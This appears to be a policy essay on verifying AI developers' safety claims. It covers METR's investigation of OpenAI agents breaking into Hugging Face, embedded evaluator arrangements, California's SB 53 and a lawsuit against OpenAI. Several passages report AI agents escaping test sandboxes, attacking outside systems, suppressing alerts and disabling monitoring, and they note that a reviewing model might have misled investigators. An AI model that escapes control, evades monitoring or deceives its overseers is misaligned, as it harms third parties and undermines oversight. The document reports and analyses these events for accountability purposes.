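A reviewer investigating an incident has less time and much messier records. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a hacking test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on 26 August.

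The reviewers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all. OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July, then invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about the data and noted gaps in it. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of model usage for the analysis.

The two sides agreed on seven questions, such as which models had taken part, what instructions they had received and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI asked for the question on whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the incident. It also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. By METR's own standard, a full investigation includes tracing misbehaviour to its root causes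 and could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

OpenAI also chose the records. It first supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a sample can show how the agents that broke in behaved, but not how typical they were. For the third visit, OpenAI searched more broadly for every agent that had used the agents' main communication channel. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

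The investigators could then test whether the new set was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from a separate copy of the channel and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity. Even if they had traced all 100 messages, about 3% of the activity could still have come from agents missing from the set. For this check, they had to trust the copy of the channel, which OpenAI had also supplied, but not OpenAI's search.

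The investigators still couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too. The transcripts were so long that the team had to leave most of the reading to another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of this second model. METR found that it made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators.

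METR published much about its procedure, including the terms, the questions, how OpenAI had selected each set of records, and the weaknesses of its analysis. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. It stated that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

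METR also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI's comments. It stood by its conclusions, but admitted that it knew a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions.

OpenAI's own account covers a longer period than METR examined. At the Black Hat security conference, the company said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and that a break-in to its own systems had continued after 13 July. METR examined neither. The sources agree on the end date. OpenAI said the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July, which matches the transcripts and Hugging Face's report. OpenAI said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator rights to an internal system on 26 June, but METR could not check this.

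OpenAI also published a written report, which METR had not seen beforehand and was not asked to verify. That report drew partly on METR's investigation, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between separate records, like those of NCMEC and the internet companies.

In a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and METR's future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Others complained about the dates and the list of questions but thought the report was much better than having only OpenAI's version. Both views seem right. Nothing in METR's account suggests that it reported anything false, but OpenAI largely determined which facts METR could report on.

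### Moving reviewers in

After a series of separate reviews, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outsiders longer placements. Anthropic announced the closest arrangement on 15 October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a METR team with "employee-like access" and says that METR publishes the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace. Anthropic can redact the team's reports but can't veto them.

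That last term is new. In March, METR had accepted a general right of veto but said it wanted to end the practice. The same right still applied to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which began before the new arrangement and used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic did not use the veto and redacted nothing.

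OpenAI announced its placements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The terms differ for each organization. Apollo describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

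| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts |
| Publication | Risk assessments | Two reports | One report, with nothing about internal-only models |
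| Company's control | Redaction, no veto | Redaction, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Redaction |

All three can tell the public when redactions have affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment from OpenAI and can bring a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its findings unredacted.

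Two restrictions could hide important findings. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the main model in the Hugging Face incident was an internal research model. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's statement that it may report a refusal to confirm and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not whether the employee had contradicted the company.

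Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before findings are published. Such a delay is normal for a security flaw, but it is harder to justify when the finding is that a risk report was wrong. If the delay lasts beyond the model's release, customers will have made their decisions without the finding.

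OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access in September, but many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also says that OpenAI has not kept its pledge, but he welcomes its choice of reviewers and its decision to allow the assessments voluntarily.

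### Access is not evidence

The Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, has objected to such arrangements because access is not evidence. A company can truthfully announce that outsiders spent four months in its offices, but readers still won't know what the outsiders examined or how likely they were to find a fault.

Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that a risk report contains a serious error. A reviewer then examines it and finds none. If the reviewer would have caught such an error 80% of the time, and never raises a false alarm, the chance that one remains is

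(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%.

If a report has a 20% chance of containing an error, and a reviewer who would catch that error only 20% of the time finds nothing, the chance is still about 17%. The company's announcement would read the same if the reviewer were much better at catching errors. Readers can tell the difference only if the reviewer describes the work, as METR did at OpenAI, or has a record of finding errors in other reports. When Anthropic announced its placement of a reviewer, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

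Two reports that METR published on 5 November show what access can and can't achieve. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence may have been accurate, but only someone with both versions could have noticed that it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure Anthropic had been.

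METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

The public saw much less of the evidence than METR did. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and added that much of what it had seen was open to several interpretations.

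That makes the redactions more serious, because the public gets one group's reading of the evidence and can't compare it with others. This is why Cotra wants developers to publish as much of the evidence as possible. METR's statement still has some value, because readers learn from it that the conclusion rests on hidden material, a fact Anthropic would have had little reason to publicize.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal, would grade such reviews on four "AI Assurance Levels", which would help readers judge them. Auditors at the first level examine a system for a limited time. Those at the fourth verify the company's claims continuously, with methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The proposal recommends the first level as a starting point for advanced AI developers in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

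METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2025 and early 2026 belong near the bottom of this scale. They lasted weeks and would probably not have exposed a company that lied consistently in its answers. The placements give reviewers a better chance of catching such lies, because a false story is harder to keep up when an outsider can look through the company's internal systems. But OpenAI decides on each of Transluce's requests for more access, so Transluce would see a hidden record only if it knew to ask for it and OpenAI agreed. A grade would show this limit, whereas "embedded" could describe almost any arrangement in which reviewers work inside the company.

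### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Even a reviewer with complete access may hesitate to criticise a company that can end the arrangement. The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution board. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested a different system with 473 factories.

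About half of the factories, picked at random, kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a common fund.
3. They sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems were also less likely to report falsely under the new one, so the false readings had more to do with incentives than with a few dishonest people.

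Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts. Honest reports apparently made it more expensive to keep polluting. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed, or whether random assignment would have worked without the repeat measurements.

AI reviewers meet few of these conditions. Developers choose them, and OpenAI also approves the individual staff that Transluce sends. Payment is the most encouraging condition, since METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation and Transluce takes none for its pilot. But a reviewer can also depend on a company for access. METR says its work relies on strong relationships with developers, and without access it would have little to review. Goodfire has a different potential conflict of interest.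 Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

So far METR has not behaved like Gujarat's old auditors. In May it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access. This one case doesn't show what would happen if a reviewer concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, when the company would have far more at stake. It also doesn't show how developers that dislike criticism would behave, since they can choose a milder reviewer or none.

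Random assignment would be awkward because few organisations are qualified and they specialise in different problems. A reviewer who knows a company well may also ask better questions, and would lose that advantage if assigned to a different company each year. A common fund would be easier to set up. Developers could all pay into it according to their size, and someone else could decide who receives the money. A developer could still refuse access.

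Repeat checks may be the easiest part to copy. The technicians in Gujarat had to measure again soon after the auditor because smoke disperses, but a transcript stays the same. A second team could re-read a random sample of the records without knowing what the first had concluded. This would expose a reviewer who misreported the facts. It would be less useful against a merely lenient reviewer, because no measurement can settle whether a risk is "low".

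The auditors in Gujarat also reported to a board that could penalise or close a factory. METR can publish a finding that Anthropic's models may have crossed a warning threshold, but under the terms of these placements the company decides what to do about it.

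## Legal duties to tell the truth

Unlike METR, a government can order a company to publish information, demand its internal records and fine it for false statements. Laws against deceptive business practices already covered what AI developers tell the public, but legislators have only recently written rules for what developers say about the dangers of their models.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The law's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which summed up its principles as "trust but verify".

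### What California requires

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the final vote, sets out the bill's requirements. The main ones apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including setting thresholds for dangerous abilities, using outside testers, and managing the risk from models that only its own staff use.

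The law concerns *catastrophic risk*, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Most of a system card, such as its coding scores, falls outside this definition.

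| Document | When the company produces it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Reviewed every year; changes published within 30 days, with reasons | The public |
| Transparency report, with summaries of risk assessments and their results | By the release of a new or substantially changed model | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
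| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | The Office of Emergency Services |

A system card can serve as the transparency report. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Companies below the revenue limit still have to report incidents, but their transparency reports need only basic facts, such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses.

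The public doesn't see the last two documents in the table. The state's public-records law doesn't apply to them, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will give legislators only anonymous, combined information about incidents each year.

The definition of a *critical safety incident* is also narrow. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report the break-in at Hugging Face, because the law covers loss of control only if it results in death, injury or catastrophic harm. KQED's claim that the law also excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running is less certain. The exclusion applies only to incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, and only if the test was designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Even if the exclusion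 did not apply, OpenAI might still have had no duty to report, because an incident counts in this category only if the deception also materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

A company may remove passages from its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for removing it allow, and keep the full version for five years. If a company removes an embarrassing test result by falsely calling it a trade secret, it must therefore still keep the result, which is evidence that the claim was false. The rule doesn't require a company to keep results that never appeared in any version of the document.

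### False statements and honest mistakes

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's models or about how the company manages that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own framework. "Materially" excludes trivial errors, and "misleading" means that a true statement can break the law if it gives the wrong impression.

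The ban does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. This protects companies that publish a lot. If each figure in a system card had a 2% chance of containing an honest error, a company that published ten figures would have an 18% chance of making at least one error, and a company that published 100 would have an 87% chance. If every error were an offence, the second company would have good reason to publish less.

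A developer has to meet both conditions, so sincerity alone isn't enough. Suppose a safety manager writes that a model has caused no serious incidents and believes it, but staff have read only 20 of several million transcripts. A court could find that sincere statement unreasonable. The exception could therefore encourage companies to keep records of how they checked a claim, because those records would be their defence.

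The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set it at $10 million, and legislators reduced it after opposition from the industry. A company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the main duties cover, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. If *q* is the chance that the state discovers a false statement and wins its case, *F* is the fine and *G* is what the company gains from the statement, the fine deters a purely calculating company only when

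*qF* > *G*.

If a company has a one-in-five chance of paying a $1 million fine for a false statement, it would profit on average from any false statement worth more than $200,000. Damage to its reputation could cost far more than the fine, so the law may deter companies mainly by producing an official finding that one of them lied.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus forming around laws that require developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

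The European Union relies more on confidential reporting to a regulator. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to send the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each of their most capable models. They have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

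The Commission gained its powers to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Europeans may therefore read less about a model than Californians do, but their regulator is better able to check whether the company told it the truth.

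### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, a few weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and had rated it capable enough to facilitate significant harm through hacking. OpenAI's safety framework called for special safeguards to prevent models with this rating from deceiving or sabotaging the company. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

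OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model combined high hacking ability with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, so on its reading it had kept its promise.

The two sides disagreed only about whether the model had to be autonomous for the safeguards to be required. The Midas Project thought a high hacking rating was enough, and OpenAI thought both conditions had to be met. Even if OpenAI was right about the wording, it judged for itself whether the model was autonomous, using indirect tests because it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. To check that judgement, an outsider would have needed the test results and the score that would have counted as autonomous.

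The law treats breaking a framework separately from lying about it, and the good-faith exception covers only statements. If OpenAI sincerely and reasonably misread its own framework, the exception would excuse a statement that it had complied, but not necessarily the release of a model without safeguards that the framework required. An ambiguous framework can help a company against either accusation, because a court would first have to decide what the company had promised.

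The Midas Project couldn't ask a court to decide, because only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. But its accusation made OpenAI explain its reading in public, which makes it harder for the company to adopt a different one later. The group could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published both a framework with a fairly specific condition and a system card that rated the model.

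### California's case against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists on its first page the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers all deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law, which allows a court to stop activities that endanger the community. That page does not list SB 53.

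Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured its customers and the public that it had suitable safeguards throughout the development of its products. In particular, it said that it monitored its models robustly, tested them in environments strong enough to hold them, and kept experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint sets several facts and allegations against these assurances:

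- OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training models and experimenting with them.
- In the weeks before the attack, it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' systems.
- By its own account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.
- Its agents also attacked other targets, including databases of computer code and a foreign government's health records.
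- It told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests.

Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, reports that the state accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring described in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. If the report is right, the alleged deception involves the kind of promise that SB 53 covers.

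The third point is the most damaging, because it comes from OpenAI and is hard to reconcile with a claim of constant oversight. The first is weaker, because a company has to switch off a model's refusals to find out how well it can hack, and OpenAI could have said so openly without contradicting a promise of secure testing. Whether an assurance was misleading also depends on its exact words. A company whose monitoring failed could still truthfully say "we monitor our tests", but not "our monitoring will detect an escape". The difference between "ignored" and "missed" affects how much blame OpenAI deserves, although the Unfair Competition Law doesn't require the state to prove an intent to deceive.

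The figure of 80 needs the same scrutiny as a developer's own numbers. Headwaters Wire noticed that the figure is "over 80" in the complaint but "at least 80" in the state's press release. Readers can't interpret either version without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted as losing control, since an agent that reaches a forbidden website is very different from one that attacks a hospital. The state may not know either, because Bonta says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

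OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI company has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so.

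The statement is a reasonable defence of what OpenAI did after July, but the accusation of deception concerns what it said earlier. Those earlier assurances would not become accurate even if other developers have the same problem and it is unfair that only one faces a lawsuit. A court hasn't yet decided whether those assurances were misleading.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct. According to Headwaters Wire, the state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. SB 53's maximum is far higher, at $1 million per violation, but under an older consumer law one misleading message can count as many violations, and 400 of them would reach the same amount. The total would depend largely on whether the court counted a violation for each statement, each publication or each recipient.

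### Vague promises

A law that punishes false statements but lets companies choose what to say gives them a reason to make few claims that could turn out to be false. According to the committee's analysis, SB 53 does not prescribe a particular standard for a framework. A developer could write, "If a model reaches our threshold for hacking, we will not release it until an outside team has failed to bypass its safeguards in 200 hours of trying," or it could write, "We apply additional safeguards as appropriate." An employee or reviewer could show that the company had broken the first promise, but it is hard to imagine evidence that it had broken the second.

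Other incentives work against vagueness. Customers may prefer a company that makes definite commitments, and a company that intends to keep a promise loses little by making it precise. But enforcement matters most for developers that don't expect to keep their promises. SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so readers can at least compare the two versions.

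Under California's Unfair Competition Law, which applies to businesses generally, a statement can be unlawful if it is likely to deceive the public, even when every word is true. A company may therefore have to answer for the impression that a vague reassurance creates. But courts distinguish claims that a reasonable person would rely on from mere boasting. "Our models are tested in an isolated environment" is probably such a claim, while "we take safety seriously" is probably boasting. The vaguer wording is therefore harder to challenge in court, as well as harder for readers to check.

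Legislators could discourage vague disclosures by requiring answers to specific questions, as STREAM does, so that "as appropriate" would no longer be an adequate answer. Choosing the questions is difficult. *Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which regulating too early may entrench ineffective policies and regulating too late leaves people exposed. A law passed in 2023 might well have required scores on tests that every leading model now passes. Legislators could have an agency revise the questions every year, but SB 53 gives no agency that job.

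### The means to check

ARI, an American advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance. It predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, tips from employees and the suspicions of the Attorney General. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill required companies to undergo an annual outside audit of whether they followed their own safety rules. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, but legislators dropped the requirement.

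Events after the Hugging Face incident fit ARI's prediction fairly well. On 3 August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They relied on news reports, some based on unnamed sources, and on accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face. They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including its internal reviews and its public statements about the attack, and warned that it could face court sanctions if it didn't. Investigators can use the reviews and statements to compare what the company said with what its staff knew at the time.

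A legal demand doesn't always produce the records it seeks. Headwaters Wire reports that Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and that the state considers the response inadequate. The complaint describes the material the state received as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. A court can order OpenAI to hand over more, but this takes time, and a developer may release several new models in the meantime.

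The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer regulator, enforces a federal ban on deceptive practices and can compel companies to produce documents before it decides whether to sue. It demanded documents in October 2026 as part of its own inquiry. Such investigations can uncover what a developer left out of its reports, which is unlikely to appear in a published framework or a summary sent to an emergency agency. But investigations usually begin after something has gone wrong.

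*Trust but Verify* takes a more favourable view of SB 53 than ARI does. It describes the law as trusting developers to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The duties in SB 53 support the first part of this description better than the second, because the state receives documents that developers write but gets no inspectors and no right to test a model. The report itself concludes that California needs to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Several of its contributors have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, so they know the subject well but not all of them are disinterested.

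To verify claims, an agency would need staff who can read transcripts, rerun tests and recognise weak elicitation. It could start by checking a random tenth of a developer's safety claims. If five of the developer's claims were false, the agency would have about a 41% chance of picking at least one of them. The developer wouldn't know which claims to prepare for, just as the factories in Gujarat didn't know which measurements someone would repeat.

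### Employees who report

An employee may be the only person who knows that a statement is false and has a reason to say so. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting that the company has broken the law's disclosure rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also let them report anonymously within the company and update them monthly on what the company has done in response.

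This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who saw a test result removed from a draft might not qualify. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. The protection also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists.

An older California law fills part of the first gap by protecting employees in general when they report to a public body what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. Before 2026, an engineer who complained that a company had misdescribed its safety tests might have had to argue that this was illegal. SB 53 makes some such statements clearly illegal, so the older law should protect more people who report them. The 15 attorneys general also demanded in their August letter that OpenAI not retaliate against staff who reported unlawful or harmful activities.

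Employees of AI companies can report only what they know, and they have much to lose by reporting it. They often own shares in their employer, and they may doubt that an outsider will understand the evidence. A precise disclosure by the company makes the decision to report easier, because employees can point to a specific falsehood without having to persuade anyone that the model is dangerous.

### The case against compelled disclosure

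Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 53, and three others wanted changes, while Anthropic supported it. According to CSIS, the US federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI because it is concerned that too many rules will hold back development. Safety staff at a company that has to satisfy several states and the European Union may also spend time rewriting the same facts for different authorities. SB 53 reduces this burden by accepting existing system cards and allowing the Office of Emergency Services to recognise suitable federal rules.

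Official documents could also make people too confident. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, he argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A framework may do the same if readers assume the state has approved it, when nobody in the government has compared it with what the company does.

Enforcement might also punish candour. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and a later research report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. In July, KQED wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed that models had escaped from tests. A developer that has kept quiet about similar incidents could conclude that this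 was wise. OpenAI's disclosure in July wasn't entirely spontaneous, though, since Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days earlier. Courts and prosecutors could lessen the problem by treating prompt, full disclosure as a reason for a smaller penalty. Legislators could help by requiring the same facts from every developer, so that the candid ones don't stand out.

In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The company argued that the law would destroy the value of its trade secrets, which would amount to taking its property without compensation, and would force it to speak against its will. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, but did not make a final ruling on whether the law is valid.

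The strength of the trade-secret argument depends on how much detail the state demands. A competitor could save months of work if it knew xAI's exact data sources, filtering methods and mixing proportions. It would learn much less from a statement that the data included public websites, licensed books and text written by other models. SB 53 avoids much of this conflict by letting companies redact trade secrets, though the state then has to trust the company's claim that the redacted material is a trade secret or ask to see the full version.

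The free speech argument could limit future laws more. American courts generally allow the government to require businesses to state plain facts about their products, but are more sceptical when it makes them express opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, because those parts probably violated the companies' freedom of speech. Requiring a developer to publish its number of test attempts looks much like requiring it to state a fact. The developer would have a better chance of persuading a court to strike down a rule that made it say how dangerous it believes its model to be, because that is closer to requiring an opinion.
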